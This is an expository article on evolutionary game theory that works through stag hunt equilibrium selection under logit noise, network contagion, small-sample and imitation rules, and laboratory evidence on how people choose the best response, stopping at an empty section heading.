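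To leave the Stag end, the population has to fall from 97.6% Stag to the tipping point at 76.5%, against its average motion. The sum f(x)/η + h(x) is −1.979 at 97.6% and −2.063 at 76.5%. The difference, 0.084, is the barrier per agent, so the average wait grows in proportion to e^(0.084N), where N is the number of agents. That factor is about 4,500 for 100 agents and more than 10³⁶ for 1,000.

The wait also includes a constant of about 18. For the 101 hunters, adding up the steps gives about 88,000 revisions per agent. If each hunter revises once a day, they would leave Stag after about 240 years on average.

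The small-noise formula counts only the payoffs that erring agents give up. In a large population, these total 1/6 per agent on the way from all-Stag to the threshold, so the barrier is 1/(6η), or 0.667 at η = 0.25. For 100 agents this gives a factor of e^67, about 10²⁹, instead of e^8.4. The formula leaves out entropy: there are far more ways to have about three quarters of the hunters playing Stag than to have nearly all of them playing it.

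| η | Wrong choices at all-Stag | Resting point near all-Stag | Tipping point | Barrier per agent | Small-noise barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 73% | 0.227 | 0.833 |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 97.6% | 77% | 0.084 | 0.667 |
| 0.30 | 3.4% | 93.8% | 81% | 0.012 | 0.556 |
| 0.34 | 5.0% | none | none | none | 0.490 |

The last two columns differ by about 0.6 as long as the trap exists, so the small-noise formula is accurate only when 1/(6η) is much larger than 0.6.

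As η rises, the resting point and the tipping point move towards each other. They meet at about 88% on Stag when η ≈ 0.321, and neither exists for larger η. At every state from all-Stag down to the Hare end, revising agents then choose Stag less often than the population plays it. At η = 0.34, the average motion takes a population from all-Stag to an even split in about 13 revisions per agent and to 1% on Stag in about 17. Raising the rate of wrong choices at all-Stag from 1.8% to 5% thus cuts the wait to about 13 revisions per agent, from 88,000 for 101 hunters and from more than 10³⁷ for 1,000.

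Under the uniform-mistake rule, the same 5% mistake rate does not remove the resting point near all-Stag, which disappears only when more than a third of choices are wrong. The logit rule removes it at a much lower mistake rate because a hunter close to the threshold loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly and so errs nearly half the time.

*On the stability of the logit dynamics in population games* (2023) proves that in every population game, with enough logit noise, the average motion has a single resting point and leads there from any start. It also proves that at low noise, every strict equilibrium, a state where each agent would lose by switching alone, has a stable resting point close to it.

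### Why the wait usually grows exponentially

While the trap exists, the population can escape only after a fixed share of its agents moves against the average motion. Doubling the population doubles the number of agents who must do so, which roughly squares the probability if their mistakes are independent. The wait is roughly the inverse of that probability.

Sandholm and Staudigl (2016), in *Large deviations and stochastic stability in the small noise double limit*, give a formula for the wait when mistakes are rare and the population is large. The logarithm of the wait is about N/η times the cost per agent of the lowest-cost route out. They cover games with any number of strategies, where much of the work is finding that route. With two strategies there is only one route, and for the hunters leaving Stag its cost is the 1/6 above. They acknowledge the common criticism that such predictions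 take too long to matter in most economic settings, and say it applies more strongly when a theory takes two limits.

*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) gives a related bound on the time until the probabilities of the different states are close to the stationary distribution. In any potential game, this time is at most polynomial in the number of players, but exponential in how reliably they choose the best response and in some features of the game's structure. The stag hunt's potential barrier grows with the number of hunters, so this bound allows for exponential waits too.

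The wait also depends on where the noise comes from. Binmore and Samuelson compare two models with 100 agents, a mutation rate of one in a thousand and an equilibrium that 33 mutations can upset. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, everyone revises together and the 33 mutations must coincide, so the expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷². In Binmore and Samuelson's own model it is about 3 × 10⁵. Their agents abandon a strategy when its payoff is lower than they hoped, then copy someone else. Both steps are noisy even without mutations, so once a single mutation brings back a strategy that nobody plays, this noise can carry the population to the other equilibrium. Halving the mutation rate roughly doubles the wait in their model, but multiplies it by more than eight billion in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's.

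### When selection is fast at any size

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, asked how much noise a fully mixed population needs to leave the status quo quickly. In their coordination game, two agents who both use the status quo get 1 each, two who both use the innovation get 1 + α each, where α is the innovation's advantage, and agents who fail to match get nothing. Everyone starts on the status quo. Selection is fast if the expected number of revisions per agent until a majority has adopted the innovation stays below a bound that does not depend on population size.

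The result depends on α and on β, the inverse of the logit noise level. At the start, an agent picks the innovation by mistake with probability 1/(1 + e^β). Kreindler and Young proved that selection is fast

- for any positive α, if β is at most 2, which means an initial error rate of about 12% or more;
- for larger β, if α is greater than (e^(β−1) + 4 − e)/β − 2.

At an initial error rate of 10%, the innovation must be about 9% better than the status quo for the second condition to hold. At 5% it must be about 81% better, and at 1% more than seven times as good. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so selection can also be fast when the advantage is slightly smaller.

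The proof establishes when the average motion has no resting point at or below one half, then uses the approximation theorem to extend the result to large finite populations. Since the average motion reaches the majority in a fixed time, a large population takes about the same time, and the approximation improves as the number of agents grows.

The stag hunt is not a pure coordination game, but it fits this description because logit agents respond only to payoff differences. An agent who switches alone loses 1 at all-Stag and 2 at all-Hare, so Hare is an innovation with α = 1. With β = 1/η, the formula guarantees fast selection when η is above 0.326, and the exact threshold is 0.321.

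Kreindler and Young report that, with initial error rates of about 5%, most of the population adopts the innovation after 20 to 50 revisions per agent. They also give an interpretation without mistakes, in which each agent has a fixed personal taste for either strategy, drawn from the distribution behind the logit rule. A large population then moves in the same way, so modest differences in taste can have the same effect as errors.

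However, the result applies only when the noise is high enough, or the advantage large enough, to remove the trap. With η = 0.25 the trap remains, and 1,000 hunters who start on Stag will in practice stay there, even though each makes a mistake in nearly 2% of revisions.

### More general results on speed

Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, give a way to bound the time a population takes to reach a target set of states without using the average motion. It requires a nonnegative function of the state that falls by at least c/N on average at each draw while the population is outside the target set. If the function starts at V, the population reaches the target set within V/c revisions per agent on average, for any population size N.

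In a two-strategy game, the share of agents not yet playing the favoured strategy can serve as this number. At η = 0.34, the share on Stag exceeds the probability of choosing Stag by at least 0.0119 from all-Stag down to an even split. The test therefore guarantees a Hare majority within about 1/0.0119 ≈ 84 revisions per agent. The average motion gives a better estimate, 13 revisions per agent, because the population moves that slowly only when about 88% play Stag.

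A population that reaches a state quickly might also leave it quickly, so Ellison and colleagues call convergence fast only if the chance of leaving the target within any fixed time goes to zero as the population grows. They extend Kreindler and Young's result to a broad family of smooth choice rules. With enough noise, all of these rules give fast convergence to a majority playing the risk-dominant strategy.

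With three or more strategies, too much noise can prevent any strategy from getting a majority, because agents who choose almost at random spread themselves evenly. For three strategies, where agents get a payoff only if they match, Ellison and colleagues show that convergence is guaranteed to be fast at intermediate noise levels if the best strategy's payoff is more than about 2.6 times the second best's. If the payoffs are too close together, no noise level produces a majority quickly.

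*Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* (Arieli and Young, 2016) shows that convergence can be slow even when the population doesn't start at a wrong equilibrium. It studies games in which, from any state, some sequence of single improving switches leads to an equilibrium. Each agent occasionally compares its payoff with that of a randomly drawn alternative and switches if the gain is larger than a random switching cost. In one of these games, with three player roles and only eight strategies in total, the equilibria are easy to find, but the time to get close to one grows exponentially with the population if the agents' switching costs are independent.

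The reason is again that the average motion can keep a large population away from equilibrium even though a path of improving switches exists. Shocks that hit many agents at once can prevent this. Suppose a breakdown in communication temporarily stops everyone who plays one strategy from learning about the alternatives. Arieli and Young prove that with enough shocks of this kind, the time to approach equilibrium stays bounded for all large populations, although each shock by itself only slows agents down. Their result does not determine which equilibrium the population approaches.

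### When the order of limits matters

The theory takes three limits, in which time goes to infinity, the population grows without bound, and the noise vanishes. Selection results take the time limit first. If the population limit is taken first, the population follows its average motion forever, and where it ends up depends on its starting state.

Even after time goes to infinity, the order of the other two limits can matter. Sandholm shows this with an example based on Binmore and Samuelson's work, an anti-coordination game in which A has a payoff of 1 against A and 3 against B, while B has a payoff of 2 against A and 1 against B. The threshold is 2/3, as in the cable game. Agents imitate one another, switching to a strategy at a rate that rises with the number of agents who play it and with its payoff, plus a small mutation rate ε.

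| Agents | ε | Where the population spends its time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | Spread widely around 64% on A |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | Close to 63% on A |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | Mostly around 68% on A, but 4.6% of the time at all-A |
| 100 | 10⁻⁷ | 83% of the time at all-A |

If the population grows first and mutations vanish afterwards, the model predicts the mixture at 2/3. If mutations vanish first, it predicts all-A, where every agent would earn more by playing B.

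Imitators can't adopt a strategy that nobody plays, so if chance takes the whole population to all-A, it stays there until a mutation occurs. Getting from the mixture to all-A takes a long run of moves against the average motion, which is very unlikely, but mutations can be made even rarer by lowering ε. The small-noise prediction is a good guide only if single mutations are much rarer than these accidental extinctions of the other strategy. For 100 agents, even ε = 10⁻⁵ isn't low enough, and in a larger population ε would have to be lower still because extinctions are rarer.

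Sandholm considers the large-population limit more relevant in economic settings, where mistakes aren't especially rare, and leaves the question open for biology, where mutation rates can be tiny. Binmore and Samuelson also prefer to take the large-population limit first, because the other order can leave the population stuck after one strategy dies out by accident. In their model, the two orders agree for coordination games and disagree for anti-coordination games. According to Sandholm and Staudigl, later work by Sandholm shows that vanishingly small changes to the model can remove the disagreement.

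Under noisy best-response rules, an agent who would gain from a strategy that nobody plays adopts it when drawn to revise, so a strategy that has died out can return. For these rules, the two orders of limits agree in every two-strategy game, but only in the limit where noise vanishes. In Sandholm's example with the mixture at 0.503, both orders select all-A, yet a large population with η = 0.1 spends its time at the mixture. Whether the two orders also agree with more than two strategies was still open when Sandholm and Staudigl wrote.

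## What changes when agents see only neighbours, small samples or other people's payoffs?

When agents see only part of the population, it can reach the selected strategy much faster, and some rules change which strategy is selected. In the stag hunt, a single mistake can move hunters who respond to two neighbours from Stag to Hare. Hunters who respond to samples of two abandon Stag without further mistakes once a few of them play Hare. Hunters who copy whoever earned the most can end up on Stag instead. If some agents see small samples and others see everyone, the population may not settle on either strategy.

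### Two neighbours on a ring

Suppose 101 hunters stand in a ring, and each plays the stag hunt with its two neighbours. If one neighbour plays Stag and the other plays Hare, the hunter does better with Hare, so Stag is the best response only if both neighbours play Stag.

Suppose everyone plays Stag and two adjacent hunters switch to Hare by mistake. Each has a Hare neighbour, so neither has a reason to switch back. The hunters on either side of the pair now have a Hare neighbour too, so they switch when their turn comes. The block of Hare players grows at both ends until it covers the ring, which takes about 50 revisions per agent. With full mixing, 34 hunters would have to make mistakes to cause the same change.

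If a single hunter switches to Hare by mistake, the outcome depends on whether that hunter or one of the two neighbours revises first. The hunter would return to Stag, but either neighbour would switch to Hare and complete a pair. Each of the three is equally likely to revise first, so the mistake spreads around the whole ring two times in three.

Leaving all-Hare is much harder. As long as two adjacent hunters play Hare, neither wants to switch, and Hare can spread from them again. At least one hunter in every adjacent pair must therefore err, which takes 51 mistakes on a ring of 101. The ring selects the same strategy as full mixing, but by a much wider margin.

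Hunters on a ring also switch to Hare much faster than hunters who mix fully. If 5% of choices are wrong, about five of 101 hunters err in the time it takes each to revise once, and most of these mistakes start a growing block of Hare players. By a rough calculation, half the hunters play Hare after about five revisions per agent. The size of the ring hardly matters, because a ring ten times as long has ten times as many growing blocks. With full mixing and the same error rate, 101 hunters needed about 3 × 10¹⁷ revisions per agent to switch.

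In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) compared two patterns of interaction to ask when predictions based on rare mistakes are relevant. Ellison concluded that history largely determines how people play in a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. When people interact with small sets of neighbours, experimentation and myopic choice may determine the outcome instead.

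*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010), a survey of this literature, gives the general result for rings in which each agent plays with the k nearest agents on either side. A block of k adjacent agents playing the risk-dominant strategy is enough to convert everyone. When the mistake rate ε is small, the expected wait for the whole ring to convert is at most of the order of 1/εᵏ, regardless of population size. For example, if each hunter plays with four neighbours on either side, four adjacent Hare players can convert a ring of a million.

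Contagion also makes the result less sensitive to how agents err. In the example based on Bergin and Lipman's work, hunters erred with probability δ when Hare was the best response and δ² when Stag was, which was enough to select Stag under full mixing. On the ring, leaving all-Stag takes one mistake, with probability of order δ², while leaving all-Hare takes 51, with probability of order δ⁵¹, so Hare is still selected by a wide margin. The general argument, which Weidenholzer credits to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, is that the number of mistakes needed to start the contagion is fixed, while the number needed to undo it grows with the population. In a large enough ring, that growth outweighs any fixed difference in mistake rates.

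The same argument deals with an objection by Kim and Wong, who showed that a third strategy can reverse the selection under full mixing even if it is worse than the other two. Suppose hunters can also poach, which always gives them the lowest payoff, and that a poacher does great damage to any Hare player they meet and half as much to a Stag player. If the damage is large enough, one poacher makes Stag the best response for the whole population. On a ring, only the poacher's two neighbours switch to Stag. The poacher then switches too, which leaves a block of three Stag players among Hare players. Best responses shrink this block from its ends until it disappears.

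### Which networks let a strategy spread

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, asked when a strategy can spread by best responses alone from a finite group to an infinite population. Suppose a strategy is the best response whenever at least a share q of an agent's neighbours play it. The contagion threshold of a network is the largest q for which the strategy can spread from some finite group to everyone. Hare is the best response when more than 1/3 of a hunter's neighbours play it, so it can spread on networks whose contagion threshold is above 1/3.

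| Network | Neighbours per agent | Contagion threshold | Can Hare spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Square grid, without diagonals | 4 | 1/4 | No |
| Square grid, with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 | Yes |
| Villages of three along a line | 4 | 1/4 | No |
| Hierarchy, three subordinates each | 4 | 1/4 | No |

On a grid where diagonal neighbours don't count, a hunter switches to Hare only if at least two of its four neighbours play Hare. A hunter beside the straight edge of a Hare block has only one such neighbour, so the block stops growing. When diagonal neighbours count, a hunter needs three Hare neighbours out of eight. A hunter beside a straight edge has exactly three, so the block grows row by row.

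A strategy stops spreading when it reaches a group whose members mostly interact with one another. Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. Hunters in a group that is more than 2/3-cohesive keep playing Stag whatever anyone outside does. On the grid without diagonals, everyone to the right of a vertical line forms such a group, because each hunter has at least three of its four neighbours in the group. In the line of villages, each hunter plays with the two others in the village and one hunter in each village next to it. If one neighbouring village turns to Hare, each hunter has one Hare neighbour out of four and keeps playing Stag.

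No network has a contagion threshold above one half. Suppose agents adopt a strategy one at a time, each only after more than half of its neighbours have adopted it. Each new adopter has more links to earlier adopters than to non-adopters, so each adoption reduces the number of links between adopters and non-adopters. A finite starting group has finitely many such links, so the spread must stop. In the stag hunt, a hunter plays stag only if at least two thirds of its neighbours do, so stag can never spread from a finite group to the whole of an infinite network where the number of neighbours has an upper limit.

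The threshold is close to one half if the number of people within n steps of an agent grows more slowly than exponentially in n, and if agents far from the starting group all have roughly the same share of their neighbours closer to that group. Morris explains that a strategy that spreads quickly reaches people who hardly interact with one another, so they lack the support to pass it on. These results do not depend on whether agents revise together or one at a time.

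### Fast and slow networks

Contagion is sufficient but not necessary for fast selection. Montanari and Saberi (2018), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, describe how mistakes can spread a strategy after best responses alone stop spreading it. On the grid without diagonals, suppose a hunter beside the straight edge of a Hare block switches to Hare by mistake. The next hunter along the edge now has two Hare neighbours, one in the block and the one who switched by mistake, and switches too. One mistake can add a whole row this way. Mistakes can also shrink the block, but a large enough block tends to grow, and the size it needs does not depend on the size of the grid.

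Montanari and Saberi measured the time until everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy under the logit rule with low noise. This time grows exponentially with a quantity Γ divided by the noise level, where Γ depends on the network and the payoffs. They found how Γ changes with the number of agents for several kinds of network:

- On grids and other networks where agents occupy a space of few dimensions and interact only within a fixed distance, Γ stays bounded, so the wait does not explode as the network grows.
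- On networks where each agent has the same number of randomly chosen neighbours, Γ grows at least in proportion to the number of agents, unless the advantage of the risk-dominant strategy is large.
- On a grid with some long-distance links added, the result depends on how common long links are. If their probability falls slowly with distance, and the advantage is small enough, the network is as slow as a random one. If it falls quickly, the strategy spreads much as it does on a grid, but small, tightly connected regions hold up the last stages.

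For the stag hunt, their condition for slow random networks holds whenever each hunter has at least four neighbours. With four neighbours each, hunters on a grid move to Hare quickly, while hunters on a random network take a time that grows exponentially with the population's size. The difference comes from how the links are arranged. A population is slowed most by a large, highly connected group with few links to the rest, and a random network as a whole is highly connected. Without mistakes, a population on such a network may never settle on one strategy, since *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) found that best responses can get stuck at one of a very large number of states with little coordination.

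All these agents have fixed neighbours. Weidenholzer also describes a model by Goyal and Vega-Redondo in which agents choose their partners and pay for each link. Suppose a link costs κ, somewhere between 0 and 2. A Hare player gains 2 − κ from any link and links to everyone. A Stag player gains 3 − κ from a link to another Stag player but would lose κ on a link to a Hare player, so it links only to Stag players. If a share x of the population plays Stag, Stag is better when x(3 − κ) exceeds 2 − κ, so the threshold is

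x* = (2 − κ)/(3 − κ)

The threshold is 2/3 when links are free and 1/2 when they cost 1. If links cost more than 1, the threshold is below 1/2, and the population plays Stag in the long run when mistakes are rare. Agents who pay for links avoid partners who play a different strategy, which removes much of the risk of playing Stag.

### Responding to a small sample

Suppose now that anyone can meet anyone, but a revising hunter sees only two others, drawn at random, and chooses the best response to those two. As on the ring, the hunter chooses Stag only if both of them play it. When a share x of a large population plays Stag, this happens with probability x², and the average motion is

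dx/dt = x² − x

which is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. The share of Stag falls from every state except the one where everyone plays it, although nobody makes a mistake in responding to what they see.

Under this equation, the odds of Stag, x/(1 − x), shrink by a factor of e for every revision per agent. A population that starts with 99% on Stag falls to 50% after about 4.6 revisions per agent and to 1% after about 9.2.

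In a population of 101, chance matters while few hunters play Hare. If only one does, each of the 100 Stag players has a 2% chance of seeing that hunter in its sample and would then switch to Hare. The Hare player sees only Stag players and would switch back to Stag. The number of Hare players is therefore twice as likely to rise to two as to fall to zero. Taking every later state into account, the probability that everyone ends up on Hare is 100/199, just over one half. If five hunters start on Hare, the probability is 97%.

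Slightly larger samples give the starting state its influence back. The table shows what happens in a large population.

| Sample size | Stag players needed in the sample | Probability of choosing Stag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x | No average movement |
| 2 | 2 | x² | Hare, from any state short of all-Stag |
| 4 | 3 | 4x³ − 3x⁴ | Stag if more than 77% start on it |
| 5 | 4 | 5x⁴ − 4x⁵ | Stag if more than 87% start on it |
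| Everyone | More than 2/3 | 0 or 1 | Stag if more than 67% start on it |

With samples of four, one Hare player in the sample isn't enough to change anyone's choice, so a few Hare players among many Stag players die out. (A sample of three can contain two Stag players and one Hare player, which makes the payoffs equal, so the result depends on how hunters break ties.)

Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, proved a general result for agents whose samples differ in size. Suppose a strategy is the only best response whenever at least a share 1/k of the population plays it, where k is a whole number of at least 2. An agent who samples k others or fewer then chooses it after seeing a single agent who plays it. Let λⱼ be the probability that a revising agent samples j others. If

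λ₁[1 − (1 − 1/k)] + λ₂[1 − (1 − 1/k)²] + … + λₖ[1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] > 1/k

then the strategy takes over from any state in which a positive share of a large population plays it. Each bracket is the probability that a sample of that size contains at least one agent who plays the strategy when exactly 1/k of the population does. The left side is therefore the probability of switching to it on the basis of a small sample, and this must exceed the share who play it already.

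The condition holds however well informed the other agents are. Hare meets the requirement for k = 2. If no one samples fewer than two others, it is enough for two thirds of revising agents to sample exactly two. For a strategy that is the best response once a tenth of the population plays it, it is enough for about 15% of agents to take samples of ten.

The population's average motion leads to the strategy, so the population reaches it quickly at any size. Agents in Young's model also respond to samples, but his result depends on how likely a society is to make rare jumps between conventions, whereas Oyama and colleagues follow the most likely course of a large population.

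### Samples of different sizes

Mixing well-informed and poorly informed agents can leave the population on both strategies. Suppose a share λ of revising hunters sample two others and the rest see everyone. When more than two thirds of the population plays Stag, all the well-informed hunters choose it, and the average motion is

dx/dt = λx² + (1 − λ) − x

Apart from all-Stag, this is zero at x = (1 − λ)/λ, which is about 82% on Stag if λ is 55%. The 45% of hunters who are well informed then all choose Stag, and the 55% who sample two others choose it 67% of the time, which gives 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.67 ≈ 0.82. If the share on Stag rises a little, more hunters leave Stag than switch to it, so the share falls again.

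| Hunters who sample two others | Where a population ends up if it starts with nearly everyone on Stag |
|---|---|
| Less than 50% | All-Stag |
| Between 50% and 60% | A stable mixture with between 67% and 100% on Stag |
| More than 60% | All-Hare |

At the mixture with 82% playing Stag, about 30% of random pairs have one Stag player and one Hare player. About one choice in six is the worse one given what the population is doing, even though everyone responds correctly to what they see.

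*Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) studies this effect in general. If all agents have the same sample size, larger than one, there is at most one resting state between the two uniform ones, and it is unstable. If some have small samples and others large ones, a mixture of the two strategies is often stable. The difference comes from the shape of the curve that plots a revising agent's probability of choosing a strategy against the share of agents who play it. With equal samples, the curve is steepest near its interior resting state, so a small change in the population causes a larger change in choices. With small and large samples together, the curve has two steep parts and a flatter one between them. A resting state on the flatter part is stable because choices there change by less than the population did.

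Arigapudi and colleagues give two reasons why agents with small samples may not learn to take larger ones. In markets such as housing, first-time buyers keep arriving and meet experienced investors. People also tend to believe that small samples represent the population better than they do. Arigapudi and colleagues find that logit agents can also be stably miscoordinated if some choose with much more noise than others. When all have the same noise level, stable miscoordination requires implausibly high noise.

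### Copying whoever did best

Imitators need to know only what others did and earned, not how the game works. Suppose 100 hunters play a stag hunt in random pairs once per round. After each round, everyone copies the hunter who earned the most, with a small chance of making a mistake. Two Stag players who meet earn more than anyone else can, so once one such pair forms, everyone copies Stag except by mistake.

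Two mistakes are enough to move the population out of all-Hare if the two players who make them are paired with each other, whereas leaving all-Stag takes at least 50, because every remaining Stag player must be paired with a Hare player. Suppose 5% of choices are mistakes. Starting from all-Hare, each pair consists of two Stag players with probability 0.0025, so at least one of the 50 pairs does in about 12% of rounds, and the population moves to Stag after eight or nine rounds on average. Starting from all-Stag, the probability that a round has no pair of Stag players is about 10⁻⁵¹. Rare mistakes therefore select Stag, the payoff-dominant strategy.

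Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, proved this result for coordination games with two strategies. The version above, which Weidenholzer uses for simplicity, has agents copy the highest earner. In the original, they copy the strategy with the higher average payoff in that round. Leaving all-Hare still takes two mistakes, but leaving all-Stag takes 26, because 26 Hare players can lower the average payoff of the remaining 74 Stag players to just below 2. Robson and Vega-Redondo also showed that the population approaches its long-run behaviour relatively quickly.

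The result depends on how agents are matched as well as on imitation. According to Weidenholzer, agents in Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model also imitate, adopting the strategy that has earned more on average, yet rare mistakes select the risk-dominant strategy. Their payoffs are averages over all possible partners, so two Stag players among 98 Hare players earn almost nothing. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, each hunter has only one partner per round, so two Stag players who happen to meet look very successful.

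Luck in matching matters less as the population grows. Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* models agents who revise one at a time and copy the strategy with the higher average payoff. For any sufficiently low fixed mistake rate, a large enough population spends nearly all its time in states where almost everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy. With many pairs, the average payoff to Stag in a round is close to three times the share of Stag players, so the strategy that earned more is almost always the best response. If the population size is fixed and the mistake rate goes to zero, Stag is selected instead, so the order of the two limits matters, as in Binmore and Samuelson's model.

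Imitation can also reverse the contagion on a ring. Suppose each hunter plays with two others on either side and copies the highest earner among them, or keeps its own strategy if it did best. A Hare player earns 8 in total from its four neighbours. In a block of four Stag players, the hunters at the ends earn 6 and the two in the middle earn 9. A Hare player next to the block sees one of the middle two and copies Stag. The block therefore grows until it covers the ring, as Hare does when hunters choose best responses.

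Stag does not spread when each hunter plays with only one neighbour on either side. A Hare player next to a block of Stag players earns 4, while the only Stag player they see, at the end of the block, earns 3. Weidenholzer describes results, obtained with Alós-Ferrer, showing that rare mistakes select the risk-dominant strategy on such a ring, but select the payoff-dominant strategy if neighbourhoods are larger and the population is large enough. In the stag hunt, two neighbours on either side make the neighbourhood large enough.

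### Trying each strategy out

An agent might not see what others do or earn. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of someone new to a town who tries each route to work a few times and then keeps the one that was best on average. In the general model, a revising agent tests each strategy k times, each time against a new random partner, and adopts the one with the higher average payoff. Because the partners differ, a strategy can do better by luck.

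Limited information can allow a strategy to survive even though it always pays less. In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1 + g and the cooperator loses l, where g and l are both positive. Defection pays more against either kind of partner, so under best responses everyone ends up defecting.

Suppose agents test each strategy once, and a share p of the population cooperates. Cooperation does better only if the agent meets a cooperator when testing cooperation and a defector when testing defection. This has probability p(1 − p), which is less than p, so cooperation dies out.

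*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2020) shows that defection can become unstable when agents test each strategy more than once. Suppose they test each twice and a small share p of the population cooperates. The probability that one of the two tests of cooperation meets a cooperator is about 2p. The payoffs from those tests are then 1 and −l, which average (1 − l)/2, while defection usually earns 0 because both its tests meet defectors. If l is below 1, about 2p of revising agents choose cooperation, compared with the p who cooperated before, so cooperation spreads.

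An agent who tests cooperation k times and meets one cooperator gets an average payoff of (1 − (k − 1)l)/k. Universal defection is therefore unstable if l is less than 1/(k − 1) and stable if l is greater. If l is 0.4, for example, defection is unstable when agents test each strategy two or three times, and stable when they test it once or at least four times.

If g is also below 1/(k − 1), the population settles at a single level of cooperation, between 28% and 50%, from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors. Under these conditions, cooperation does better exactly when an agent's tests of it include more cooperating opponents than the agent's tests of defection do. Either set of tests is equally likely to include more cooperators, so this happens at most half the time, and cooperation can't settle above 50%. The level is about 28% with two tests and rises with k while the conditions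 hold. The condition on g matters less than the one on l. With two or three tests, cooperation settles between 24% and 33% for any g, provided that l is below 1/(k − 1).

In the stag hunt, trying out both strategies is equivalent to sampling other hunters' choices, because Hare always pays 2 and only the tests of Stag are informative. With two tests, a hunter chooses Stag only if both partners play it, so Hare takes over, as it does with samples of two. With one test, a hunter chooses Stag with probability x, and the share of Stag is equally likely to rise or fall. In a population of 101, the share changes at random until everyone plays the same strategy. The probability that this strategy is Stag equals the share of hunters who started on it, and from an even split this takes about 70 revisions per hunter.

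In *Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez proposed using single tests with a little noise to coordinate devices, such as drones, that must choose a common radio channel. They proved that a large population quickly reaches the best option if matching on it gives a higher payoff than matching on any other, and failing to match gives the same payoff whatever one chose. The stag hunt doesn't meet these conditions, since a player who fails to match gets less from Stag than from Hare.

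Stag would spread from a small share if a hare hunter also went home with nothing unless the partner made the same choice. If x is the share of Stag, Stag would then do better in the test with probability x. Both tests would yield nothing with probability x(1 − x), and the hunter would then choose at random. The share of Stag would therefore grow at the rate x(1 − x)/2, rising from 1% to one half in about nine revisions per agent.

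The table compares these rules in the original stag hunt. Where it gives a mistake rate, 5% of choices are wrong.

| Rule | Information used | Strategy selected | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, full mixing, 5% mistakes | What everyone plays | Hare | About 3 × 10¹⁷ revisions per agent for 101 hunters starting on Stag |
| Best response on a ring, 5% mistakes | What two neighbours play | Hare | Half on Hare after about 5 revisions per agent, at any size |
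| Logit choice on a random network, four or more neighbours, low noise | What neighbours play | Hare | Wait grows exponentially with the population |
| Best response to samples of two, no mistakes | What two random agents play | Hare | From 99% on Stag to 1% in about 9 revisions per agent |
| Best response, 55% sample two and 45% see everyone, no mistakes | What two agents or everyone play | Hare, or a mixture with 82% on Stag, depending on the start | Fast at any size |
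| Copying the highest earner, all at once, 5% mistakes | What others played and earned in one round | Stag | 8 or 9 rounds on average for 100 hunters starting on Hare |
| Copying the higher average, one at a time, low fixed mistake rate, large population | What others played and earned in one round | Hare | Slow from all-Stag, as with full mixing |
| Testing each strategy once, no mistakes | Own payoffs | Either, with a probability equal to its initial share | About 70 revisions per agent for 101 hunters from an even split |
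| Testing each strategy twice, no mistakes | Own payoffs | Hare | From 99% on Stag to 1% in about 9 revisions per agent |

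## Do people and AI agents choose as the model says?

In laboratory coordination games, people usually choose the best response, and in several experiments they did so more than 90% of the time. Their other choices fit the theory less well. People tend to make these choices less often when they would lose more payoff by doing so, as under the logit rule. But the choices also come mainly from people who dislike the current outcome, and tend to favour the outcome those people prefer. Where a group ends up depends more on its first rounds than on long-run selection, because a session lasts a few hundred rounds at most. Language models in a population also tend to follow their recent partners' choices, but many favour one option because of its name.

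### How often people choose the best response

In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) had groups of 20 people play a coordination game for 200 rounds. In each round, everyone chose # or & at the same time, and payoffs depended on how many of the other 19 made the same choice. In one version, 11 people preferred # and nine preferred &. Those who preferred # earned 57 points times the share of others on # if they chose #, or 43 points times the share on & if they chose &. For those who preferred &, the multipliers were 33 for # and 67 for &.

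A person who prefers # does better choosing it when at least 9 of the 19 others do, and a person who prefers & does better choosing # only when at least 13 do. The game therefore has three equilibria: everyone chooses #, everyone chooses &, or each group chooses the one it prefers.

Lim and Neary ran three versions of the game, with different group sizes and payoffs, in 12 sessions with 240 students in Hong Kong. More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round, and this share rose as the sessions went on.

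Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, found that 96% of choices were best responses. According to Lim and Neary, the game was formally the same as theirs but played on a network, and the participants knew neither the network's structure nor one another's payoffs. Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, ran a third experiment with five options instead of two, and over 90% of choices were still best responses.

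These figures don't show that people compare payoffs, because when 18 of 20 people already choose #, best response, habit and copying the majority all lead to the same choice. Lim and Neary also acknowledge that their design may have pushed people towards myopic best responses, since participants saw only the previous round's totals and their own payoff, and had ten seconds to decide. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) compared a highly clustered network with a random one and found that people did not simply best-respond to their neighbours. Simulations of the game matched the laboratory results only after the researchers replaced best response with the rule that participants actually used.

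### What deviations depend on

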